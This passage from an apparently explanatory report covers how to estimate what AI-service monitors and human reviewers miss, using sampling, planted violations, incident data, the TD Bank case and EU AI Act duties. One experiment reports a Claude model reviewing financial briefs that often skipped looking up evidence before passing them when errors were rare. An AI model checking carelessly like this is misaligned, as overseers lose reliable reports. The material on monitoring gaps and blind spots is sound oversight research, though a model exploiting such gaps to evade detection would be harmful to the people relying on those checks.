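Suppose the chatbot's reviewers divide their 3,000 readings between the 10,000 unflagged interactions with the highest scores, of which they read 2,000, and the remaining 979,911, of which they read 1,000. Each interaction they read has a weight of 5 in the first group and about 980 in the second. If they find two violations in the first group and none in the second, they estimate that the alerts missed ten. The 90 violations from the alerts each have a weight of 1, provided that reviewers read every alert. The estimated false-negative rate is therefore 10/100, or 10%, which matches the true rate.

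If one of the 1,000 low-scoring interactions had also been a violation, the estimate would have jumped to 990/1,080, or 92%. *PinSieve* limits extreme weights for this reason, which makes the estimate steadier but tends to understate the misses among low-scoring items. The same problem arises in medicine. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports a simulation in which the usual corrections did badly when there were few false negatives.

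Pinterest samples items in proportion to their views and risk score. It adds a small constant to the score so that every item has some chance of selection. Over a year, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size weighted by views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, adding the risk score narrowed the uncertainty range by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the range 2.9 times as wide as it was with the unmodified score.

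The method is weakest for kinds of violation the detector doesn't recognise. These may score as low as a request for a recipe, and sampling near the threshold will not find them. In the divided sample, even if 1,000 readings from the low-scoring group turn up no violations, there could still be about 2,900 misses in that group, three times as many as the plain random sample allowed.

### Planting known violations

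A team can also test the detector on violations the team has prepared and count how many it flags. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), 100 known violations are enough to measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within roughly 8.5 percentage points. Finding 100 real violations by random sampling would require reading about 1,000,000 of the chatbot's interactions, so teams usually write their own.

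The company can use the detector's estimated sensitivity to work out the total number of violations. If reviewers confirm 90 violations a day and the detector catches 90% of the planted ones, the total should be about 90/0.9, or 100 a day.

But this assumes that planted violations are as hard to catch as real ones. Anthropic's two-step classifier missed a much smaller share of artificial data leaks than of real overstepping. Part of that gap comes from comparing different kinds of misconduct, but it still shows how much the estimated miss rate depends on the test cases. If the chatbot's detector caught 95% of planted violations but only 50% of real ones, and reviewers confirmed 90 real violations, the company would estimate a total of 95 when there were actually 180.

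People also plant only the kinds of cases they have thought of. If developers use the same planted cases to tune the detector, its score on them will rise even if it doesn't get better at detecting anything else. The company needs new cases regularly, preferably from someone who didn't build the detector and has studied what real offenders do.

### Comparing alerts with reports from people

A company can also check its detector against reports from users and staff. For each correct report, it looks at whether the detector had already flagged the case, as OpenAI did with its employees' reports about coding agents.

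The comparison overstates sensitivity if people and detectors catch the same things. Suppose 60 of the chatbot's 100 daily violations are blatant and 40 are subtle, and the detector catches all the blatant ones and 30 of the subtle ones. If users report 20 violations, all blatant, the detector will have flagged every one. The company will calculate a sensitivity of 100% instead of 90%, and won't learn about the ten subtle violations the detector missed.

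Dobi and colleagues add that users don't report prohibited content they went looking for, and that rare violations produce too few reports to analyse. At Pinterest, the measured share of views going to prohibited content was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports. A fall in complaints is therefore poor evidence that a service has become safer.

Some harms, though, can be found only through reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies may be unable to detect incidents whose effects are spread thinly over many people. If a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly wrong advice about a welfare benefit, no single conversation will look suspicious, and the first sign may be a queue at an advice centre. The company learns of such cases through complaints, the police or the press. Sidhu and colleagues also note that established high-risk industries collect reports of near misses,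 whereas AI has no widely adopted system for this. A near miss caught by luck may therefore never be recorded, even though it reveals the same weakness as an accident.

### Correcting the alert rate

If the company knows its detector's error rates, it can try to calculate the true rate of violations from the share of interactions flagged. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, write it as

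true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the earlier equation for the share flagged, solved for the base rate. The chatbot's detector flags 1.0089% of interactions. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.0%, the formula gives 0.000089/0.89, or 0.01%, which is correct. A small mistake about specificity ruins the answer:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated rate of violations | Violations a day |
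|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.10% | −1,025 |
| 99.0% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 99.1% | 0.12% | 1,222 |

The calculation subtracts one number from another that is almost equal to it. To know the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, the company would have to label about 3.8 million harmless interactions, and the error in the estimate would still be as large as the true rate. Sensitivity matters much less, because assuming 50% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only from 0.01% to 0.018%.

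A negative rate is an obvious warning, whereas the 0.12% in the table is just as wrong but looks plausible. Apart from chance variation, a negative rate means that the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share of flags. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct a language model's judgments of whether pairs of review comments were similar, and set any negative result to zero. That is a common convention, but a company that followed it in a compliance report would report zero violations because of a measurement error.

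The correction can be imprecise for common conditions too. Edwards and colleagues applied it to 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the study measuring the test's specificity included only 32 uninfected people.

Researchers have begun to apply the formula to language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the grader's error rates from a separate set of labelled examples. Those rates must also hold for the live data, and they may not if the examples are easier or come from another month. Pinterest samples its validation items the same way as the data it wants to correct. It normally reports the uncorrected rate, and applies the formula once the labeller's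 false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For the chatbot's detector, the false-positive rate is about 99% of the measured rate.

The formula can't correct the results of a detector that flags nothing. If the sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both zero, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no estimate. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with the ordering agent, whose automatic check gave no signal to correct.

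### What people noticed at Microsoft

Incident records are another way to see what monitors miss. The earlier finding that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It compares generative AI incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024 with an equal number from the company's other cloud services.

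| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents reported by monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues say the share of human reports was high partly because the services were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. Many monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of cloud service. They were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 elsewhere. Users often had to report bad answers themselves, because a model can return nonsense without causing a technical error. Chen and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to oversensitive settings. For example, one monitor reported an incident whenever more than 4% of requests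 failed within an hour, and a lower limit would have produced more false alarms.

These percentages are shares of recorded incidents, not the monitors' error rates. An incident that neither a person nor a monitor noticed is missing from the data. If people had overlooked every problem the monitors missed, the monitors' share would have been 100%. The 11.0% is the share of the monitors' reports that were false, or one minus precision. To calculate a false-positive rate, Chen and colleagues would have needed to know how often the monitors correctly raised no alert.

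The incidents were also mostly technical. Among the serious ones that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, 49.8% involved poor performance, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid outputs, including faulty content filters. The figures therefore can't be applied to policy violations, which users often have reason to hide. They also cover only one company, up to February 2024, and its monitors may have improved since. Users noticed bad answers first because software that checks whether a service responds doesn't detect that the response is wrong, and this probably holds for policy violations too.

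### The transactions TD Bank left out

Banks have dealt with these problems for much longer. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, they must look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Large banks check transactions against rules called scenarios, such as a limit on cash deposits within a few days. A transaction that meets a scenario's conditions triggers an alert, and an analyst decides whether to investigate further or file a report.

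Banks check their thresholds with below-the-line testing, a form of the sampling near the threshold described above. Analysts examine transactions that fell just short of an alert, and if too many of them should have led to a report, the bank considers lowering the threshold. An executive at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, described this procedure to colleagues in 2018, after another bank had got into trouble partly for stopping it. By then, TD Bank had effectively stopped too, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

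These details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), the charging document in a case where the bank pleaded guilty. The bank had also excluded whole types of transaction from its monitoring system, which was a bigger problem than the untested thresholds. These included most cheques, transfers between its own accounts and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and household bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored.

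Below-the-line testing could not have found this gap, and even a perfect scenario would have missed the excluded transactions, because they were never compared with any threshold. If violations were spread evenly over all transactions, a system that screened 8% of transactions and caught 90% of the violations among them would catch about 7% of all violations. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the excluded transactions included both high and low risks.

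A monitoring system can also cover a product in name only. In August 2020, TD Bank added payments through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. These flagged deposits above $10,000 or transfers above $9,000 within five days. But the bank limited a customer's Zelle payments to $10,000 in 30 days, so ordinary use could hardly ever trigger an alert. Staff still told a regulator in 2021 that the bank was monitoring Zelle with scenarios. Some employees kept asking for a suitable scenario, but managers put the project on hold.

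Employees had warned about the larger gap too. After a risk assessment in 2012, a manager rejected a proposal to monitor clearing-house payments, and proposals in 2019 and 2020 also failed. Budget pressure was a major reason. When the bank did change its scenarios, it was almost always to reduce the number of alerts and the cost of reviewing them.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, which agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, found that the bank had failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. Investigators could establish this later because the bank still had records of the transactions it hadn't monitored. If an AI service doesn't log its traffic, investigators have much less evidence to examine.

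### Where AI services have similar gaps

AI services can exclude activity from monitoring without anyone intending to hide it:

- A provider may keep no log of some traffic, or delete it quickly, to protect privacy or save money.
- People can download some models and run them on their own computers, where the developer sees neither the prompts nor the answers.
- Staff may use custom tools that bypass the monitor, as some did at OpenAI.
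- A rule may exempt certain actions, such as Claude Code's edits inside a project folder.
- A service may add voice or images but keep a detector and thresholds designed for text, much as TD Bank did with Zelle.

Responsibility for a service is often divided as well. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the signs of an incident may be split among the model's developer, a cloud provider and the company that built the application, so none of them sees all the signs. The application company may know that a customer complained, while only the developer can see that the same fault has appeared in dozens of other applications.

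A provider can find some of these gaps by comparing counts. If it billed customers for 1,000,000 requests yesterday but the detector scored only 920,000, someone should find out what happened to the other 80,000. Planted violations also help if the team sends them through every route into the service, including the mobile app, the voice feature and the tools that employees built for themselves. Neither method works for a model running on a stranger's laptop, because the developer has no count to compare and no route to test. The developer will usually learn of misuse only if a victim, a researcher or the police report it.

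## What happens when a person reviews an alert

A reviewer may dismiss an alert even when the detector has caught a real violation. Suppose a parent tells a pharmacy's chatbot that her child weighs 12 kg and that she has the stronger of two paracetamol syrups for children. A few messages later she asks how much to give, and the chatbot answers 7.5 ml. That is a normal dose of the weaker syrup but about twice the right dose of the stronger one. A classifier for unsafe medical advice scores the answer 0.62, above the threshold of 0.5, so the software alerts a reviewer.

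### From the alert to a decision

The alert contains the chatbot's answer, the score and the rule behind it. A reviewer who saw nothing else would probably close the alert, because 7.5 ml is a common dose. To find the mistake, she has to read the earlier messages and know that the syrup comes in two strengths. Without that context and knowledge, she would judge the answer no better than the classifier did.

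The reviewer then has to check whether the advice breaks a rule, whether the parent could still act on it, and whether the chatbot has told other parents the same thing. Searching for other cases takes the longest, and a reviewer with five minutes per alert may never get to it.

| Decision | When it fits | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | The answer was harmless | A real violation leaves the queue |
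| Correct the single case | The answer was wrong but the cause is isolated | The chatbot repeats the mistake with other customers |
| Escalate | The reviewer lacks the knowledge or authority to decide | The case waits in someone else's queue |
| Pause the feature or the service | Harm is continuing and could reach many people | Customers lose a service that was mostly safe |

Here the reviewer should warn the parent at once and pause all answers about doses until someone fixes the fault. If she isn't allowed to do that, she must escalate the alert to someone who is, such as the duty pharmacist, and the company needs a second contact in case the pharmacist doesn't answer. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists intervening in a malfunction and taking manual control among an overseer's tasks. A reviewer whose screen offers only "confirm" and "dismiss" can do neither. When an alert concerns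 a user's conduct rather than the chatbot's, the options also include a warning, a ban and, rarely, a referral to the police.

The review record should state what the reviewer saw, what she decided and why, how long she took and whom she told. It should also identify the versions of the chatbot and the detector, since either may change later. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing systems rarely connect monitoring signals, accountable people and compliance evidence with one another. As a result, an auditor may find an alert and a later software fix but no record of who judged the case in between.

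*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that declaring human oversight proves nothing by itself. It recommends examining how often reviewers reject or correct a model's output, their reasons, their training and the time they spend. A high correction rate is not necessarily a good sign, so someone also has to read individual cases. The same applies to appeals, which a different person should decide. Few appeals may mean that a company treats users fairly, or that users don't know they can appeal or are afraid to.

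### Rare targets

In the earlier example of a chatbot with 1,000,000 interactions a day, less than 1% of the alerts were real. Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are that rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search images somewhat like those at airport baggage checks. The participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

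Psychologists explain the change with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell targets from other things (d′) from how much evidence the person wants before answering "yes" (the criterion, c). If H is the share of targets found and F the share of false alarms, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had ten people look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects. They missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 31% when 2% did, while false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. With these averages, d′ is about 3.7 in both conditions, but c rises from 0.6 to 1.4. The participants could still tell tools from other objects, but they had become much readier to answer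 "no".

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, the criterion moved towards "no" by 1.8 standard deviations, and d′ didn't change reliably. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results. Caruso and colleagues also obtained usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

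In fast tasks, the effect may simply come from people answering too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff let another ten people press a key to reverse their previous answer, and these people missed only 10% of the rare tools. They had often noticed the tool just after pressing "no". Participants took less than three seconds per display on average, so someone who spends five minutes on an alert should be much less likely to make this kind of slip. A reviewer who closes alerts in seconds might still make it, and an undo button to correct it would be easy to add.

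Experts doing slower work can also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, they missed 12%, and seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

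None of these experiments used conversations. If the chatbot's ten reviewers missed 30% of the violations they opened, they would find about six a day instead of nine. The share they missed would depend on the precision of the queue, not on the base rate in the service, so a second detector that raises precision from 0.9% to 29% might help reviewers recognise violations as well as save them time.

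Reviewers could also miss a rare kind of violation, such as a credible threat, in a queue full of common ones, such as spam. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the rare ones may have been harder to see, and the effect may not carry over to alert review.

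Rarity can also make reviewers more likely to confirm an alert. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards "no" was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without such feedback. When one category became rarer, people began to put milder examples into it. Applying a content policy resembles sorting more than searching, so reviewers who get no feedback might respond to a fall in violations by confirming milder ones. The company's count of violations would then fall less than the actual number.

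### Planting cases for reviewers

Most attempts to reduce misses of rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven methods, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback was the only method that increased detection of rare targets, but it also increased false alarms.

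In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. When the researchers spread 50 more displays with a T among these and gave feedback on the added ones, students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Further experiments suggested that the planted targets helped by making targets seem more common. The benefit was limited mainly to targets that looked like the planted ones, so planted spam probably wouldn't help reviewers find threats.

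Planted cases also measure how many violations reviewers miss. Many countries require airports to project fictitious weapons into images of real bags, and screeners who miss too many have to retrain. A company could do the same with alerts, as long as its software stops a planted case before anyone bans an invented user. Evans and colleagues blocked their cases from the hospital's official reports and revealed that a case was planted only if a radiologist tried to report it as abnormal.

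Having two people review each alert may work as well as planting cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image, but double reading takes twice the staff time. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) found that motivation and misleading people about their performance both help. Misleading reviewers would be unwise for a company, because those who wrongly believe they have missed violations may start confirming harmless cases.

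### When a reviewer trusts the software too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's judgment without enough checking. In alert review, a high score can lead a reviewer to see misuse in a harmless conversation, and a label such as "low risk" can lead them to overlook a dangerous one. There is still little research on this in computer security. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a 2024 review of 48 articles, found no earlier review that considered how automation in security teams affects bias, complacency and trust.

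*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from three studies in which people looked for mistakes in the record of an AI agent's work. The existing display was a long list of steps with summaries in between, and participants using it missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using the new display found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

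Faster review at the same accuracy helps a team with a backlog. The added confidence is a drawback, because a reviewer who feels sure is less likely to ask for a second opinion. Displaying assumptions would probably have helped in the pharmacy case, where the line "assumes the weaker syrup" would have revealed the error. The software can only display an assumption if it can detect that it has made one.

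More accurate AI may also make a reviewer's job harder. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that as errors become rarer, people miss a larger share of those that remain, so checking very accurate output can cost more than checking poor output. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as the AI improves. Higher volume can also outweigh the gain in accuracy. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

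A company can't easily tell from agreement rates whether its reviewers are adding anything. Suppose a model suggests a verdict on each of 1,000 alerts and is right about 950. A reviewer who accepts every suggestion will be right 95% of the time, the same as the model alone. Another reviewer who corrects 40 of the 50 wrong suggestions and accepts the rest will be right 99% of the time, but will still agree with the model 96% of the time. The company can distinguish the two reviewers only by looking at alerts where the suggestion was wrong. It could plant alerts with wrong suggestions, or hide the suggestions from half of the reviewers and compare their verdicts with the others'.

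Experiments like these don't measure how often reviewers err at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI either is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone, and argues for supervision while the agent is working.

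### Alert fatigue

A reviewer with alert fatigue may skim alerts or stop opening them, whereas one affected by rarity or automation bias still opens them. Most research on alert fatigue comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Tariq and colleagues reviewed this research in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025, and papers such as *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) now explore using AI agents to help investigate alerts.

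*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) cites studies in which 90% of alerts were false and more than 40% of centres were short of staff. It says that overloaded analysts neglect real threats, burn out and leave, which adds to the workload of those who remain. The figures are second-hand and will vary between centres. Even so, if 10% of alerts are real, that proportion is about eleven times the one in the chatbot's queue.

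A company can look for fatigue in its own records. If reviewers spend less time on each alert as a shift goes on and also miss more planted cases, they are probably tired or bored. Speed alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because experienced reviewers also work faster. Shorter shifts and more varied tasks might help, but reviewers would still be working through a queue that contains almost nothing worth finding.

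### Replacing alerts with a ranked list

The Delphi Research Group at Carnegie Mellon University collects public-health data such as counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Its system processes up to 5 million data points a day, and its reviewers look for outbreaks and errors in the data. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group stopped using threshold alerts.

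The group had tried alerts based on how far each value lay from its recent average. This produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, so the reviewers abandoned them and inspected the data by hand. The reviewers chose what to inspect partly from what they had heard on the news, and they missed important events, especially in small regions. Grouping the alerts didn't work either, because nobody could know in advance whether to group them by region, disease or data source. Cases also rise before deaths do, so two alerts on the same day may be unrelated.

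Joshi and colleagues blame the thresholds for part of this. Engineers would have had to keep adjusting them across millions of data streams, and each adjustment tended to favour the kinds of anomaly that reviewers already knew about. Thresholds also don't distinguish a value just above the limit from one far above it. When the alerts were dull, reviewers couldn't tell whether the day was calm or the thresholds were badly set.

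The new system scores each data point by how far it departs from what users expect and lists the highest scores first. Reviewers read down the list until the items no longer seem worth their time. For each item, they can compare it with neighbouring regions, the state and the country, then record the type of event and its severity. People still make the judgments because a jump in hospital admissions, for example, may reflect a new rule about how hospitals count patients.

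The group registered its evaluation plan in advance and measured the system over three months while adding filters, summary maps and a history of scores. Reviewers recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two when they inspected the data by hand. Per minute, they recorded 54 times as many events as with manual inspection and five times as many (six in the paper's conclusion) as with a bare ranked list. These figures imply that reviewers worked about ten times as fast with the bare list as by hand.

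The 54-fold gain was measured against reviewers who had already stopped using the alerts, although the abstract calls it an improvement over "traditional alert-based methods". Only three reviewers took part, and they gained experience as the system changed. They recorded more events, but nobody measured whether they missed fewer. They corrected none of their records during the trial, compared with at least three over a similar period with the bare list. This could mean that they made better judgments or that they rechecked less.

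A ranked list suits an AI service with more alerts than its staff can read, but several differences limit the comparison:

- Diseases don't try to stay low on the list, but a user who plans fraud can rephrase his messages until they look ordinary.
- Delphi ranks data by how unusual they are, so the pharmacy's ordinary-looking wrong dose would have ranked low.
- The ranking runs once a day. A parent who is about to give a double dose can't wait until the next morning.
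- Delphi's reviewers can stop whenever the list gets dull. A company with a legal duty to investigate certain cases cannot, and it needs a rule about how far down the list to read.

A service could send alerts immediately for the few kinds of violation that are both urgent and severe, and rank everything else. It would still need to sample lower-ranked cases to test the ranking.

### Software that closes alerts

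Many alerts never reach a person because other software handles them first. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 119 publications on such tools and divides the work into four stages. Filtering removes alerts that look false, triage ranks the rest, correlation joins alerts that belong together, and generative models add explanations or summaries.

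Each stage can hide a mistake. A filter might close the pharmacy alert because 7.5 ml matches a table of doses. Correlation might merge it with forty complaints about opening hours from the same evening. A summary might read "customer asked about a child's dose, chatbot gave the standard amount", which is accurate but omits the stronger syrup. The reviewer is likely to agree with that summary because nothing in it looks suspicious.

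Automatic closures can also corrupt the company's data. If the log gives the same status to alerts that software closed and alerts that a person judged false, an engineer may later use both as examples of harmless behaviour when training a new detector. The new detector will then learn the software's mistakes. The log should therefore record who or what closed each alert.

Language models that review other models' work may check it less carefully when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, some containing one wrong figure, and could look up the correct figures in company accounts. When 2% of the briefs contained an error, it looked up nothing in three out of four reviews. In one part of the experiment, it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error,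 so it evidently could do the task but often didn't check. The experiment tested one model on one task, but a company that uses a model for triage can easily check whether the model opened the evidence before closing an alert.

The most reliable way to estimate how many real violations the software closes is to have people read a random sample of the closed alerts. Suppose software closes 8,000 of the chatbot's 10,089 daily alerts, and reviewers who read 400 of those find two real violations. That rate of 0.5% implies that the software closes about 40 real violations a day. Because the reviewers found only two, the true number could be anywhere from about five to well over a hundred. If the reviewers overlook 30% of violations, as in some of the experiments on rare targets, the best estimate rises to 57.

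Testing closed alerts takes much less reading than testing unflagged traffic. To show with 95% confidence that the software closes no more than ten real violations a day, reviewers would have to read about 2,400 closed alerts and find no violations. The same test on unflagged traffic would require about 300,000 interactions. Reviewers should get the sampled alerts unlabeled and mixed into their normal queue, because they may be less careful with a case if they know the software has closed it.

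Ordinary checks of unflagged cases also protect an organisation against a weak detector. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the main US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it by adding ordinary reviews. With perfect flagging, 21 and 27 jurisdictions met the target. The combined method was therefore less dependent on the AI in the simulation, though these results depend on the simulation's assumptions.

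### The privacy cost of human review

When the chatbot's ten reviewers read 960 randomly chosen alerts a day, about 951 of them concern harmless interactions. At that rate, strangers read nearly 350,000 harmless interactions a year, some of which may be about illness, debt or a failing marriage. Reviewing a sample of closed alerts or unflagged traffic adds to that number, and the company has even less reason to suspect the people in those samples.

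Reviewing an alert accurately can require reading private information. The pharmacy reviewer had to read what the parent had written about her child, because she would have missed the wrong dose if she had seen only the chatbot's answer. She didn't need the parent's name to judge the dose. A service can hide names at first, show more of the conversation when the reviewer gives a reason, and let a different employee look up the customer's contact details if someone has to warn the customer. Microsoft similarly requires a manager to approve access to flagged prompts. Hiding names doesn't always keep people anonymous, because what they write often identifies them.

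People who know that strangers may read their messages might also stop asking for help. That would matter most for someone who asks a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or an abusive partner because he is too ashamed to ask anyone else. A company can't measure this from its alerts, since the conversations never take place.

With automatic closing, people read fewer conversations, which is a reason to use it even when staff have time to spare. The company can also test its reviewers on invented conversations, which expose nobody, though these can't fully replace real ones. Deleting alerts soon after the software closes them protects users, but it leaves nothing to sample and no evidence for users who want to appeal. A company can compromise by keeping a small random sample under strict access rules and deleting the rest.

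## Turning legal duties into alerts

Deleting logs protects users' privacy, but the law may require an organisation to keep them. The European Union's AI Act requires this for AI systems it classes as high-risk, along with monitoring, human oversight and reports of serious harm. Many of these duties depend on words such as "appropriate" and "serious", but a detector needs a number and a threshold. To automate alerts, an organisation has to choose a measurable proxy for each duty, and it can do well on the proxy while breaking the law.

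### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act gives different duties to a system's provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and its deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives sorting CVs and scoring loan applicants as examples of high-risk uses. The Act's own list includes software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. If an ambulance service buys such a program from a software company, the company is the provider and the ambulance service is the deployer.

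Under Article 12, the program must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These logs are meant to help people identify risks and major modifications, and to let the provider and the deployer monitor the program (European Commission, *Article 12*). The provider chooses which events to log, except for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

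Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to design the program so that the people in charge of it can understand its limits, detect and deal with anomalies, disregard its ratings, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness of the bias is easier to document than resistance to it. An hour's training would make every call handler aware of the bias, but they might still accept wrong ratings as often as before.

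Article 26 requires the ambulance service to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the program according to the provider's instructions, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the service has reason to believe that the program endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An alert could supply that reason, so the service needs another way to rank calls while the program is off.

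Article 72 requires the software company to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the program is in use, to check whether the program still meets the Act's requirements. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 72*, the monitoring system must be documented, proportionate to the risks and based on a written plan. Drift detectors could be part of that system. But the company may see only calls and ratings, while the ambulance service or a hospital knows what was wrong with the patient, so the plan has to specify who sends that information to whom. Article 73 also requires the company to report serious incidents within days.

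### Which rules apply, and from when

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency calls, hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and toys. The Council of the European Union (2026) explained alongside the final text that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the national authorities.

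The Omnibus also replaced the binding template for providers' monitoring plans, which the Commission was supposed to adopt, with a voluntary one. The Commission now has to publish this template with guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed rules apply. A voluntary template lets providers fit plans to their own organisations, though regulators may find such plans harder to compare. The dates do not seem to have moved again. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still gave 2 December 2027 as the date for a related duty, the assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights.

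It is less clear whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones the parts of the Act that contain Articles 12, 14 and 26, but not the part that contains 72 and 73. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* accordingly dates the reporting duty from 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed. The Act also exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every system now in use will have been on the market before that date, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report before December 2027. That seems the better reading, but it is an inference from several provisions, so a cautious provider would prepare its reports now.

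The exemption could also outlast the delay. If the software company sells its first copy in 2027 and never significantly redesigns the program, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, so a publicly run ambulance service could not rely on the exemption after that date.

### What counts as an incident

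California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require incident reports, but from developers of frontier models (the largest general-purpose models) rather than from providers of every high-risk use. Sidhu and colleagues compare how the two laws define an incident. New York's legislature first tied its definition to death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage, but later adopted California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced in December 2025 that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU deadlines below come from the European Commission's *Article 73*.

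| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
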